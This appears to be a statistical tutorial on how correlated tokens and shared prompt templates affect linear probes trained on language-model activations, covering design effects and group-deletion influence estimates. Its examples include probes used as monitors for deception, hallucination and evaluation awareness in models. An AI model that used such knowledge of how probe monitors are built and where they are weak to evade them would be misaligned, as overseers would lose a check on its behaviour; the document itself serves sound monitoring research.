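# How correlated tokens and shared prompt templates influence the fit of a linear probe

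## Probe training data and the groups within it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers train probes to find out whether these numbers contain information about, for example, the truth of a statement or an intention to deceive. Developers also use probes as monitors because they add very little computation to running the model.

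The labelled examples used to train a probe rarely come from independent sources. A single thousand-token answer can supply a thousand examples, and a dozen templates can produce every prompt in a dataset. Examples from the same source resemble one another, so removing all the examples from one source and retraining can change the probe far more than the usual checks of one example at a time would suggest.

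### The probe and its loss

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token position. Its length is 768 in GPT-2 Small and several thousand in larger models. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) writes the activations of one layer as an S × D matrix, where S is the number of token positions and D is the length of each activation. A probe can work on each position separately, or it can first combine a text's activations into a single vector, often by averaging.

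A row, from here on, is one training example of the probe: an activation vector $x_i$, from one token or averaged over several, with a label $y_i$ of 0 or 1. The probe itself is a logistic regression. Its coefficient vector $\theta$ has one entry for each dimension of the activation, and the fitted probability that row $i$ has label 1 is

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta^\top x_i}}$$

A constant 1 at the end of every $x_i$ supplies the intercept. Fitting the probe means finding the $\theta$ that minimises the penalised logistic loss over all $n$ rows:

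$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The sum is the cross-entropy, which is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The last term is the L2 penalty, which keeps the coefficients small, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. In the scikit-learn library, the user instead sets C, which equals $1/\lambda$. Some programs average the cross-entropy over the rows instead of summing it, which makes the penalty $n$ times as strong for the same $\lambda$.

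At the minimum the slope of the loss is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\,x_i=\lambda\theta$$

Each row contributes its activation multiplied by its residual $y_i-p_i$. If fifty rows have similar activations and residuals of the same sign, their contributions point in similar directions and add up.

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how sharply the loss rises around the minimum:

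$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I,\qquad w_i=p_i(1-p_i)$$

The weight $w_i$ is at most 0.25, when the probe is undecided at $p_i=0.5$, and falls to about 0.01 at $p_i=0.99$. Rows that the probe already classifies with confidence therefore add little curvature. If there are fewer rows than coefficients, the sum alone has no inverse, and only the penalty makes $H$ invertible. (Many programs leave the intercept out of the penalty; the matching diagonal entry of $\lambda I$ is then zero.)

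Summing the loss over rows assumes that the labels are independent given the activations. Their joint probability is then the product of the separate probabilities, and the logarithm of that product is a sum. People minimise the same sum when the rows are dependent, and the result can still be a good classifier. But a source with 500 rows then contributes 500 terms to the loss, even if those rows hold less information than 500 independent ones, and $H$ no longer measures how precisely the data determine $\theta$.

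### Tokens from the same text

Most language models that generate text compute the activation at each position from all the tokens up to that point, so the activations at two positions in one answer are computed from much of the same input. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured how similar this makes the activations. They centred and scaled the activations, then averaged the dot product between vectors a fixed number of positions apart, in five open models and two collections of English text. The similarity fell with distance and levelled off at a plateau at long distances. In deeper layers, it fell more slowly and the plateau was higher. When they shuffled the positions within each text, the similarity no longer depended on distance, but the plateau remained because it comes from the average activation of the whole text.

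The plateau is harder to deal with when fitting a probe, because keeping only every tenth token would reduce the similarity between neighbours but leave the component that all positions share.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured the same property in *Priors in Time* by projecting a token's activation onto the space spanned by the activations before it. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the activation's variance. Five hundred vectors span a large space, so this figure does not mean that two tokens have a correlation of 0.8. They also found that the correlations change with position in the text, so any single number for the similarity of tokens within a prompt is an average over pairs with different correlations.

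Using several answers to one prompt creates the same problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that the answers share the prompt's difficulty, its topic and any influence it has on the model. For one measurement in that paper, treating rows as independent would have overstated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

A real dataset shows how labels add to the dependence. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. A second model with web search marked the entities in each answer and labelled each one as supported or hallucinated. Every token in an entity span took the span's label, and all other tokens, called background tokens, were labelled 0.

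The spans are short. In Llama 3.1 8B's test answers, for example, the median span had 5 tokens, and nine in ten had 13 or fewer. An answer could have up to 2,048 tokens, so most of its rows are background. To offset this imbalance, Obeso and colleagues gave entity tokens extra weight in the loss.

Copying a label to a whole span also copies any mistake in it. In a check with planted errors, the annotating model wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities. In a typical span, one such mistake produces five wrong labels, all on neighbouring tokens with similar activations. The activations are probably more similar because Obeso and colleagues read them about 95% of the way through the model, and Cagnetta and Acevedo found that the component shared by a whole text was largest in the deep layers they measured.

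The prompts behind these answers have a structure of their own. Some came from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 questions. The rest came from an extension about ten times as large, which Obeso and colleagues built in four parts:

- 1,000 narrow seed topics, such as the replication of viral DNA, with 20 questions on each
- 500 questions about notable people, all from a fixed template
- about 1,000 requests for text with references
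- 500 questions about well-known court cases, from a set of predefined templates.

They also added the same instruction to the end of every long-form question, to give as many specific details as possible. No deletion test can show how much the probe depends on that instruction, because deleting every row that contains it would leave only short trivia answers.

### Prompts from the same template

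A template is fixed wording, including a system prompt, that is combined with different content to make many prompts. Probe researchers often use templates because they allow contrastive pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the phrase that carries the label.

Hai and Li (2026) built such a dataset in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* to study how well probes detect demographic information. Their grid has 340 context cells, each a sentence frame filled with one piece of content. The cells cover 44 professions in 5 frames, 20 character traits in 3 frames and 20 activities in 3 frames. One profession frame is "The {M} works as a {C}", where C is the profession and M is a demographic marker such as "man" or "woman". The label records which marker the sentence contains.

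Each of the four dimensions (gender, race, religion and age) has eight marker pairs. The appendix shows that these pairs rotate over the cells, so each cell gets one pair. This makes 340 contrastive pairs, or 680 marked sentences, for each dimension. A further 680 neutral sentences use the same cells with words such as "person" in place of a marker. The main text instead describes the cells as crossed with all eight pairs, which would make 2,720 contrastive pairs for each dimension.

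Hai and Li averaged the activations over the tokens of each sentence, so each sentence is one row. This removes the dependence between tokens, but not the dependence between sentences that share a frame. Eleven frames, counting the trait and activity frames separately, produced all 680 marked rows, and each profession frame produced 88 of them, or 13%. The penalty also matters for this dataset because a probe on GPT-2 Small has 768 coefficients to fit from 680 rows.

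A second design puts the contrast in the system prompt, the instruction that comes before a conversation. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on pairs of examples with the same factual statement as the model's answer. One system prompt in each pair tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive person. They dropped the last five tokens of each answer so that the probe could not use the truth of the finished statement, and averaged the activations of the remaining tokens into one row of training data.

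In this design the template determines the label. Deleting the honest template would delete every row of one class, so the smallest template group that makes sense to remove is the pair of system prompts. A single probe has only one such pair, so its training data cannot show how it would change under other wording. To find out, Natarajan and colleagues generated 57 further pairs and compared 2,000 probes that differed in system prompt, set of facts, layer and choice of tokens. The system prompt explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the set of facts explained 2.5%. On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. These figures compare separately trained probes, so they do not estimate the effect of removing one template from a mixed training set, but they suggest that the wording around the content deserves at least as much attention as the content.

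If a template and a label occur together, a probe can learn the template. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a probe meant to distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. The standard version classified more than 94% of ordinary-use prompts as tests when they had the format of a benchmark question, regardless of which layer it read. A probe trained on paired data, in which format and context vary separately, learned to distinguish the contexts. This comparison required a record of each prompt's format.

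### Nested and crossed groups

A group, which statisticians call a cluster, is a set of rows that share a source, such as a prompt or a template. Most rows belong to several groups at once, and how those groups overlap matters.

Groups are nested when each smaller group lies inside one larger group. In the hallucination data, each token belongs to an entity span, each span to an answer, each answer to a prompt, and many of the prompts to a seed topic. Deleting a topic deletes everything below it, so treating the topic as the group also accounts for the dependence between tokens of the same answer.

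Groups are crossed when the members of one group are spread over several groups of another kind. Each of Hai and Li's 44 professions appears in all five profession frames. Deleting one frame removes 88 marked rows, but every profession still appears in the other four frames. We therefore learn almost nothing about professions from a test that removes frames, or about frames from a test that removes professions.

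*Framing the Narrative* (2026), on ideological mimicry in language models, has a larger example of crossed groups. It pairs each of 116 survey questions with up to 2,700 biographical profiles, so each row belongs to one question and one profile, and neither grouping contains the other. A check using standard errors that account for both groupings did not change the estimated effects. Large effects stayed significant, but several small effects of race and age lost significance.

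Many datasets mix the two arrangements. In the bias grid, professions are crossed with profession frames but never appear in a trait frame. The hallucination data is mostly nested, but it has a crossed part that is easy to overlook. The training set has about 25,000 answers from five models, and the long-form questions for all five came from one pool of about 22,000. The two main models each answered 8,000 of these questions. If the two draws were independent, about 2,900 questions would appear in both sets.

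### Within-group correlation and the design effect

The within-group correlation, $\rho$, states how similar rows of one group are compared with rows of different groups. Take any number attached to each row, such as one coordinate of the activation or the probe's score. Its variance has a part between groups, $\sigma_b^2$, and a part within groups, $\sigma_e^2$, and

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_e^2}$$

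$\rho$ is also the correlation between two rows drawn at random from the same group. At $\rho=0$, rows from the same group are no more alike than rows from different groups, and at $\rho=1$, all rows in a group are identical.

Suppose a group has $m$ rows, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their mean collects $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of size $\rho\sigma^2$, all divided by $m^2$:

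$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar z)=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the variance to that of $m$ independent rows. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, traces the design effect to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It uses the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert's term, pseudoreplication, for the underlying mistake of counting repeated measurements of one unit as if they were separate units.

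With 20 tokens and $\rho=0.9$, the design effect is $1+19\times0.9=18.1$, so the 20 tokens carry about as much information about a mean as 1.1 independent ones. Adding more tokens from the same text hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$, here 1.11. The value 0.9 is illustrative, and the actual correlation depends on the model, the layer and the quantity. Even a low correlation greatly reduces the effective number when the groups are large. At $\rho=0.1$, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a design effect of 100.9 and counts as about ten independent ones.

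Published correlations for language model outputs are lower than 0.9 but still reduce the effective sample size substantially. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines when language models name particular people, reports $\rho=0.258$ within prompts at 20 rows per prompt. This gives a design effect of 5.90, so 2,400 rows are equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and undue agreement in Google's Gemini models, reports $\rho=0.171$ for 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. The design effect is 5.15, the effective sample size is about 1,716, and the published confidence intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow. Both correlations are for scored answers, and activations of neighbouring tokens may well be more alike because they share almost all of their context.

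The formula applies to a mean, and a probe depends on a difference between classes. Consider the simplest version of that difference, the mean activation of rows with label 1 minus the mean for label 0, along one coordinate. For groups of equal size its variance grows by

$$1+(m-1)\,\rho_y\,\rho$$

where $\rho_y$ is the within-group correlation of the labels. Economists know this as the Moulton factor. If every row in a group has the same label, $\rho_y=1$ and the full design effect applies. In a contrastive pair the labels are always opposite, so $m=2$, $\rho_y=-1$ and the factor is $1-\rho$. At $\rho=0.9$ the pair gives a tenth of the variance that two unrelated rows would give, because whatever the two texts share cancels in the subtraction. Token labels that vary within an answer fall in between: 20 tokens with $\rho_y=0.2$ and $\rho=0.9$ have a factor of 4.4. A penalised probe with thousands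 of coefficients follows no formula this short, but the direction of the effect should be the same.

*Who Gets Named* makes the same point about comparisons between models. Each prompt went to every model, so grouping by prompt makes those comparisons more precise, and the ordinary design effect would adjust their standard errors in the wrong direction. *The Granularity Gap* also repeats its prompts across eight model variants, so its factor of 2.3 is a reasonable caution about an average score but is poorly suited to differences between models.

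Subtracting one member of a contrastive pair from the other removes only what the two share. If changing "man" to "woman" shifts the activation by a different amount in each frame, the differences from one frame will still resemble each other and so form a group.

With groups of equal size $m$, a common estimate of $\rho$ is $(B-W)/(B+(m-1)W)$, where $B$ and $W$ are the mean squares between and within groups from a one-way analysis of variance. When each prompt has a single label, the estimate should be calculated separately within each class. Otherwise the difference between the classes, which the probe is meant to find, counts as similarity within prompts. In one comparison in *Who Gets Named*, pooling the two classes raised the design effect from 3.83 to 5.35.

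Second, when groups differ in size, using the plain average group size understates the design effect for an overall mean. The correct calculation uses the size-weighted average, $\sum m_g^2/\sum m_g$. For nine answers of 100 tokens and one of 2,000, the plain average is 290 tokens and the size-weighted average is about 1,410.

Third, each coordinate of the activation has its own $\rho$. The probe's score $\theta^\top x_i$ and its residual $y_i-p_i$ are more useful to examine than any one coordinate, because they reflect the directions the probe uses.

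### Identifiers to record for every row

The first practical step, before any fitting, is to store prompt, pair, content and template identifiers for every row alongside the activations. The table shows what these identifiers would be in the two datasets, along with the number of groups among the marked sentences of one dimension in the bias grid.

| Identifier | Obeso and colleagues | Hai and Li | Question it answers |
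|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | One question, with its answer | One sentence (680) | How much does the probe depend on this one text? |
| Pair | None | Two sentences that differ in the marker (340) | Does the probe change if this contrast is missing? |
| Content | Seed topic, person or court case | Profession, trait or activity (84) | Will the probe work on new subject matter? |
| Template | Biography or legal wording | Sentence frame (11) | Will the probe work with new wording? |

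Some datasets need more columns. The hallucination data need the name of the model that wrote the answer and a span identifier, because the labels originate at the span level. The bias grid needs a column for the marker pair. The eight marker pairs rotate over the cells, so some of them could fall mostly in certain frames. Counting marker pairs by frame would show whether this happened.

The identifiers also determine what a held-out test can show. Hai and Li kept all sentences from one context cell, meaning one frame with one profession, trait or activity, in the same cross-validation fold. This keeps the two members of a pair together, but the same frame can still appear in training and test data with different content. Random folds raised the AUC, the chance that a random positive row scores above a random negative one, by at most 0.011. This suggests that splitting cells across folds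 inflates the score very little in this dataset, where the balanced design leaves little within a cell for a probe to exploit. Measuring the effect of shared templates would require folds that hold out whole frames.

Which identifier matters most should depend on how the data were produced. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need for clustering depends on how researchers sampled the units and assigned the treatment, and that correlation within groups is not enough to establish it. For a probe, the relevant levels are those at which the examples were sampled and the labels were set. The system prompt determines the label in the deception data, while the hallucination data are sampled by prompt and labeled by span.

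A few habits make the record more useful:

- Assign the identifiers when generating the prompts. Recovering a template from finished text is slow and error-prone.
- Include the system prompt and any fixed closing instruction in the template identifier, since both are part of the wording.
- Count the rows and the labels in every group. This shows at once whether one group dominates and whether a template contains only one class.
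- Tabulate each pair of identifiers. If every value of one occurs with a single value of the other, the groups are nested. If not, they are at least partly crossed.

Storing one row per token, with a prompt identifier, is also worthwhile even when the probe will use prompt averages, because the rows can be averaged at any time but cannot be recovered from the averages. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes an evaluation reported only at the coarser level. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that 4 of 328 test prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card gives results only by prompt, so nobody can now work out the rate per response, which is the figure that matters to users.

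## Calculating what happens when a group is deleted

Once every row has a group identifier, the deletion effect of a group is the difference between the original probe fit and the fit without that group's rows. Three formulas estimate this difference from the original fit alone. They differ only in how they treat one small matrix that describes the group.

### Notation for one group

The probe has $d$ coefficients, including the intercept, and is fitted to $n$ rows, of which $m$ belong to group $g$. All the quantities below use the fitted probabilities of the original probe.

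| Symbol | Size | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $X$, $X_g$ | $n\times d$, $m\times d$ | Activations of all rows, and of the rows in the group |
| $e=y-p$, $e_g$ | $n$, $m$ | Residuals of all rows, and of the rows in the group |
| $W$, $W_g$ | $n\times n$, $m\times m$ | Diagonal matrices of the weights $w_i=p_i(1-p_i)$ |
| $H=X^\top WX+\lambda I$ | $d\times d$ | Hessian of the penalised loss |
| $U=W_g^{1/2}X_g$ | $m\times d$ | The group's activations, each multiplied by $\sqrt{w_i}$ |
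| $r=W_g^{-1/2}e_g$ | $m$ | The group's residuals, each divided by $\sqrt{w_i}$ |
| $A=UH^{-1}U^\top$ | $m\times m$ | Group leverage matrix |

The product $U^\top U=X_g^\top W_gX_g$ is the group's contribution to the Hessian. Dividing a residual by $\sqrt{w_i}$ expresses it in standard deviations, because $w_i=p_i(1-p_i)$ is the variance of a 0/1 label that equals 1 with probability $p_i$.

The diagonal entries of $A$ are the leverages of the rows,

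$$h_i=w_i\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

Each diagonal entry lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly a row determines its own fitted value. The off-diagonal entries, $\sqrt{w_iw_j}\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_j$, are the overlaps between rows.

Overlap differs from plain similarity of activations because the $H^{-1}$ in the middle shrinks the directions in which the whole dataset supplies a lot of curvature. If two tokens are alike only in a component that every prompt has, their overlap can be small, whereas a component specific to their own prompt contributes much more. The similarities that Cagnetta and Acevedo measured therefore suggest that tokens of one text will overlap, but they cannot replace the entries of $A$.

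### First-order influence

First-order influence starts from a tiny reduction in the group's weight. Suppose each row of the group counts $1-t$ in the loss instead of 1, and let $\theta(t)$ be the probe that minimises this loss. Then $\theta(0)$ is the original probe and $\theta(1)$ is the probe refitted without the group. At every $t$ the slope of the loss is zero:

$$\lambda\theta-X^\top e+t\,X_g^\top e_g=0$$

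The residuals depend on $\theta$. Differentiating with respect to $t$ at $t=0$ gives $H\theta'(0)+X_g^\top e_g=0$. First-order influence follows this initial slope all the way to $t=1$:

$$\Delta_{\text{first}}=-H^{-1}X_g^\top e_g=-H^{-1}U^\top r$$

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) write the same formula with a plus sign because they use the gradient of the loss instead of the residual.

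The expression is a sum over rows, so the influence of a group is the sum of the influences of its rows. After one calculation per row, estimating the influence of any group requires only addition.

But the slope soon changes from its initial value. As $t$ grows, the loss has less curvature in the directions of the group's activations, so each further reduction in weight tends to move the probe more. The residuals on the group's rows also usually grow as the probe stops fitting them. First-order influence leaves out both changes.

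### The Newton step

The Newton step works with the loss that remains after the deletion. At the original coefficients, the slopes from all the rows and the penalty add up to zero. Without the group's contribution, the remaining slope is $X_g^\top e_g$, and the remaining Hessian is $H-U^\top U$. One step of Newton's method jumps to the minimum of the quadratic function with this slope and this curvature:

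$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}}=-(H-U^\top U)^{-1}X_g^\top e_g$$

In this form, every group needs a new inverse of size $d\times d$. A matrix identity reduces the new work to a system of size $m\times m$. Multiply $H-U^\top U$ by $H^{-1}U^\top$:

$$(H-U^\top U)H^{-1}U^\top=U^\top-U^\top UH^{-1}U^\top=U^\top(I-A)$$

Multiplying by $(H-U^\top U)^{-1}$ on the left and $(I-A)^{-1}$ on the right gives

$$(H-U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top=H^{-1}U^\top(I-A)^{-1}$$

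Since $X_g^\top e_g=U^\top r$, the Newton step becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}}=-H^{-1}U^\top(I-A)^{-1}W_g^{-1/2}e_g=-H^{-1}U^\top(I-A)^{-1}r$$

The Newton step differs from first-order influence only by the factor $(I-A)^{-1}$. In *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023) show that in linear regression, multiplying a group's residuals by this matrix gives the residuals the group would have had if the regression had been fitted without that group. Similarly, the Newton step uses the first-order formula but replaces the group's residuals with estimates of its left-out residuals.

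Pregibon developed this kind of estimate for single rows of a logistic regression in 1981, and Preisser and Qaqish extended it to whole clusters in 1996. The statistics package SAS provides the cluster version as DFBETAC, which also allows for an assumed correlation between the rows of a cluster. With that correlation set to zero, DFBETAC matches the formula above with the penalty removed.

### Rescaled influence

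Rescaled influence calculates the Newton step for each row separately and adds the results. For a single row, $A$ is just the number $h_i$, so

$$\Delta_{\text{rescaled}}=-H^{-1}\sum_{i\in g}\frac{e_i}{1-h_i}\,x_i=-H^{-1}U^\top(I-\operatorname{diag}A)^{-1}r$$

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) proposed the rescaled influence function as a replacement for first-order influence that needs almost no extra computation. The estimate for a group is still the sum of the estimates for its rows, but it omits every off-diagonal entry of $A$.

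Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, relate these approximations through the expansion

$$(I-A)^{-1}=I+A+A^2+A^3+\cdots$$

First-order influence keeps only the identity matrix. In linear regression, each further term adds one order to the Taylor series of the refitted coefficients. The term $A$ covers pairs of rows, $A^2$ chains of three, and so on. Rescaled influence keeps the parts of every term in which a row affects only itself.

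A probe with only an intercept is simple enough that all three estimates can be checked by hand. Suppose it is fit without a penalty to 100 rows, half with each label. The fitted intercept is 0, each row has weight 0.25, and $H=25$. The table shows the change in the intercept after deleting some of the rows with label 1.

| Rows deleted | First-order influence | Rescaled influence | Newton step | Refit |
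|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.100 | −0.101 | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| 20 | −0.400 | −0.404 | −0.500 | −0.511 |
| 40 | −0.800 | −0.808 | −1.333 | −1.609 |

All the rows are identical except for their labels, so the overlaps are as large as the leverages. Each leverage is only 0.01, so rescaling the rows one at a time changes little. The Newton step is a close approximation until the deletion removes most of one class.

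### What the Newton step leaves out

For a squared loss, the Newton step is exact because the loss is quadratic. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) proves this for least squares with an L2 penalty by splitting the equations for the coefficients into the part from the deleted rows and the part from the remaining rows.

In a logistic regression, the weights $w_i$ depend on the predicted probabilities, so they change when the probe's coefficients change. The Newton step still uses the old weights. In the intercept example, deleting 20 rows and refitting lowers the remaining weights from 0.25 to 0.234, which is why the Newton step gives −0.500 but the refitted intercept is −0.511. After deleting 40 rows, the weights fall to 0.139 and the gap is much wider. Deleting all 50 rows with label 1 would give a Newton step of −2, but the refitted intercept would have no finite value.

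It is harder to say how large this error can be in general. Koh and colleagues bound it by a quantity that grows with the square of the number of deleted rows and with $1/(\sigma_{\min}+\lambda)^3$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty. A probe with more coefficients than rows has $\sigma_{\min}=0$, so halving the penalty $\lambda$ makes the bound eight times as large. In experiments, the error is much smaller than the bound on most datasets.

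Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, obtained sharper results for logistic regression with independent Gaussian rows. Averaged over random groups of $k$ rows and ignoring logarithmic factors, the error of the Newton step scales as $kd/n^2$, and the gap between the Newton step and first-order influence scales as $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$. The ratio of the second scaling to the first is $\sqrt{k/d}+\sqrt{d/k}$, which is about 14 for $k=20$ rows and $d=4{,}096$ coefficients.

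This supports using the Newton step for a probe with small groups and many coefficients. However, the ratio can't be used as a prediction, because the proof requires both $k$ and $d$ to be much smaller than $\sqrt n$, which is about 141 for 20,000 rows. The proof also assumes independent Gaussian data, and activations are neither independent nor Gaussian.

To check the Newton step's prediction for a particular deletion, one can calculate the gradient of the remaining loss at the predicted coefficients. If the penalty applies to every coefficient, the distance from these coefficients to those of the refitted probe is at most the norm of this gradient divided by $\lambda$. The check takes one pass over the data. With a weak penalty, the bound can be too loose to help, and a second Newton step or a full refit is then the better test.

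### Identical copies of a row

The effect of overlap is easiest to see when a group consists of $m$ identical copies of one row with leverage $h$. Every entry of $A$ then equals $h$, and every entry of $r$ is the same. Multiplying $r$ by $A$ simply multiplies it by $mh$, so

$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{first}}}{1-mh}$$

Koh and colleagues proved this result for the change in a test prediction. They also showed that the correction factor lies between 1 and $1+\sigma_{\max}/\lambda$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty. A strong penalty keeps the factor close to 1 because deleting the rows leaves the penalty's curvature in place.

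Deleting only one copy changes the probe very little, because the other copies still hold it in place. Hu and colleagues calculated the ratio for linear regression. Deleting all $m$ copies has

$$\frac{m(1-h)}{1-mh}$$

times the effect of deleting one. With 20 copies and a leverage of 0.03, the ratio is 48.5. Anyone who tested each copy separately and added up the results would expect 20, and would miss more than half of the effect.

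Longer prompts make this worse in a way that leverages hide. Let $q=w\,x^\top(H-U^\top U)^{-1}x$, which compares one copy with the curvature that remains after the whole group has gone. The matrix identity gives $h=q/(1+mq)$, and the correction factor becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-mh}=1+mq$$

For 20 copies with $h=0.03$, $q$ is 0.075 and the factor is 2.5. If the same prompt supplied 100 copies and the weights stayed the same, the factor would rise to 8.5 but each copy's leverage would fall to 0.009, so the individual rows would look more harmless even though the group mattered more.

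### Rows that overlap without being identical

Real tokens overlap to different degrees, so no single number $h$ describes a prompt. The eigenvectors of $A$ and their eigenvalues replace it. Each eigenvector is a pattern of residuals across the group that $A$ multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue $a$. The matrix $(I-A)^{-1}$ multiplies the same pattern by $1/(1-a)$, so the Newton step splits the residuals into these patterns and multiplies each by its own factor.

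The largest eigenvalue has a direct interpretation. It is the largest share of the curvature that the group supplies in any direction of coefficient space:

$$a_{\max}=\max_{v}\frac{v^\top U^\top Uv}{v^\top Hv}$$

If a prompt supplies 60% of the curvature in some direction, deleting the prompt leaves only 40%, and the same push moves the probe 2.5 times as far. Koh and colleagues likewise describe the correction as large when few of the remaining rows lie in the direction of the deleted ones.

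Because different patterns get different factors, the correction can change the direction of the estimate as well as its size. Take two rows with label 1, each with leverage 0.2, and an overlap of 0.15 between them. The probe gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so their entries in $r$ are 2 and 0.5. For a new activation $x$, the estimated change in the probe's score is $-s^\top(I-A)^{-1}r$, where $s=UH^{-1}x$ contains the overlap of $x$ with each row, leaving out the weight of $x$. If $s=(0.1,-0.3)$, the estimate is $-s^\top r=-0.05$ without the correction and about $0.07$ with it.

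First-order influence predicts a change of −0.05 in the score, and rescaled influence predicts −0.06. The Newton step predicts +0.07 because the first row was also helping the probe fit the second. When both are deleted, the second row's residual more than doubles, from 0.5 to 1.13, while the first row's rises only from 2 to 2.71.

Koh and colleagues built a larger example of this kind from 120 synthetic points in 60 dimensions. They picked the pairs of points whose first-order and Newton changes pointed in the most different directions, then solved for a test point that would expose the difference. For some pairs, the two estimates had opposite signs. They searched for these cases deliberately, so the example proves that sign changes are possible but can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

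### A worked example with 20 tokens per prompt

In a hypothetical example, a probe is fitted to 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens each, or 20,000 rows. Every row has a leverage of 0.03, so the leverages add up to 600. A penalised probe with several thousand coefficients could have this total, because the penalty reduces the effective degrees of freedom below the number of coefficients.

Within a prompt, all the weights are equal, all the residuals are equal, and every pair of tokens has overlap $0.03\rho$, where $\rho$ is the overlap as a fraction of the leverage. At $\rho=0$ the tokens have nothing in common that matters to the probe, and at $\rho=1$ they are identical.

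The group leverage matrix has 0.03 on the diagonal and $0.03\rho$ everywhere else. Equal residuals form one of its eigenvectors, because each row of the matrix has the same sum. That sum is the eigenvalue:

$$h+19\rho h=h(1+19\rho)$$

The Newton step is therefore first-order influence multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-h(1+19\rho)}$$

The expression $1+19\rho$ has the same form as the design effect for a group of 20 rows. The value of $\rho$ can differ between the two, because the design effect uses the within-group correlation of a chosen quantity, while this formula uses the overlap.

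| $\rho$ | Total leverage | Largest eigenvalue of $A$ | Rescaled influence ÷ first-order | Newton step ÷ first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.030 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.315 | 1.03 | 1.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.543 | 1.03 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 1.03 | 2.50 |

At $\rho=0.9$, first-order influence gives 46% of the Newton step. Rescaled influence raises this only to 47%, because it corrects each token just for its own leverage, which is small.

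Total leverage is the trace of $A$, the sum of its diagonal. It is $20\times0.03=0.6$ in every line of the table, whatever the overlap. The trace also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, so increasing the overlap concentrates the same total in one large eigenvalue. At $\rho=0.9$, one eigenvalue is 0.543 and the other 19 are 0.003 each.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend summarizing a group's leverage by the trace because it is easy to compute and adds up across groups, though they note that other matrix norms would also work. For tokens from one prompt, the largest eigenvalue is more informative because it distinguishes a prompt with 20 distinct tokens from one with 20 nearly identical ones.

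A large eigenvalue still only shows what a deletion could do. The actual effect also depends on the residuals.

### Residuals that cancel

In a logistic regression, a row with label 1 always has a positive residual, and a row with label 0 always has a negative one. If every token of a prompt carries the prompt's label, the tokens' residuals all have the same sign, as in the table above. When the labels vary within a prompt, some of the residuals cancel.

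Suppose 10 of the 20 tokens have label 1 and 10 have label 0, with residuals of equal size. The residual vector is also an eigenvector of $A$, but its eigenvalue is $h(1-\rho)$. The correction factor is 1.03 at $\rho=0$, 1.02 at $\rho=0.5$ and 1.003 at $\rho=0.9$. The first-order estimate also shrinks as $\rho$ rises, because nearly identical activations with opposite residuals nearly cancel in $X_g^\top e_g$. At $\rho=1$ they cancel completely, so the estimated change is zero even though the largest eigenvalue is 0.6.

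Most token-labelled prompts lie between these two cases. With 15 tokens of one label and 5 of the other, the average residual is half as large as with 20 of the same label. At $\rho=0.9$, this average is still multiplied by 2.19, and the deviations from it by 1.003. The deletion effect is smaller than for a prompt with a single label, but first-order influence underestimates it by about the same fraction.

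Ignoring overlap can make the rescaled influence estimate too large as well as too small. It is too large for contrastive pairs, which have opposite labels but similar activations. Suppose each text has a leverage of 0.3, which is plausible when a dataset such as Hai and Li's has fewer rows than coefficients, and suppose $\rho=0.9$ with residuals of equal size. The correct factor is $1/(1-0.3\times0.1)=1.03$, but rescaled influence uses $1/(1-0.3)=1.43$, which overstates the Newton step by 39%.

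### Why the theory of rescaled influence does not cover tokens

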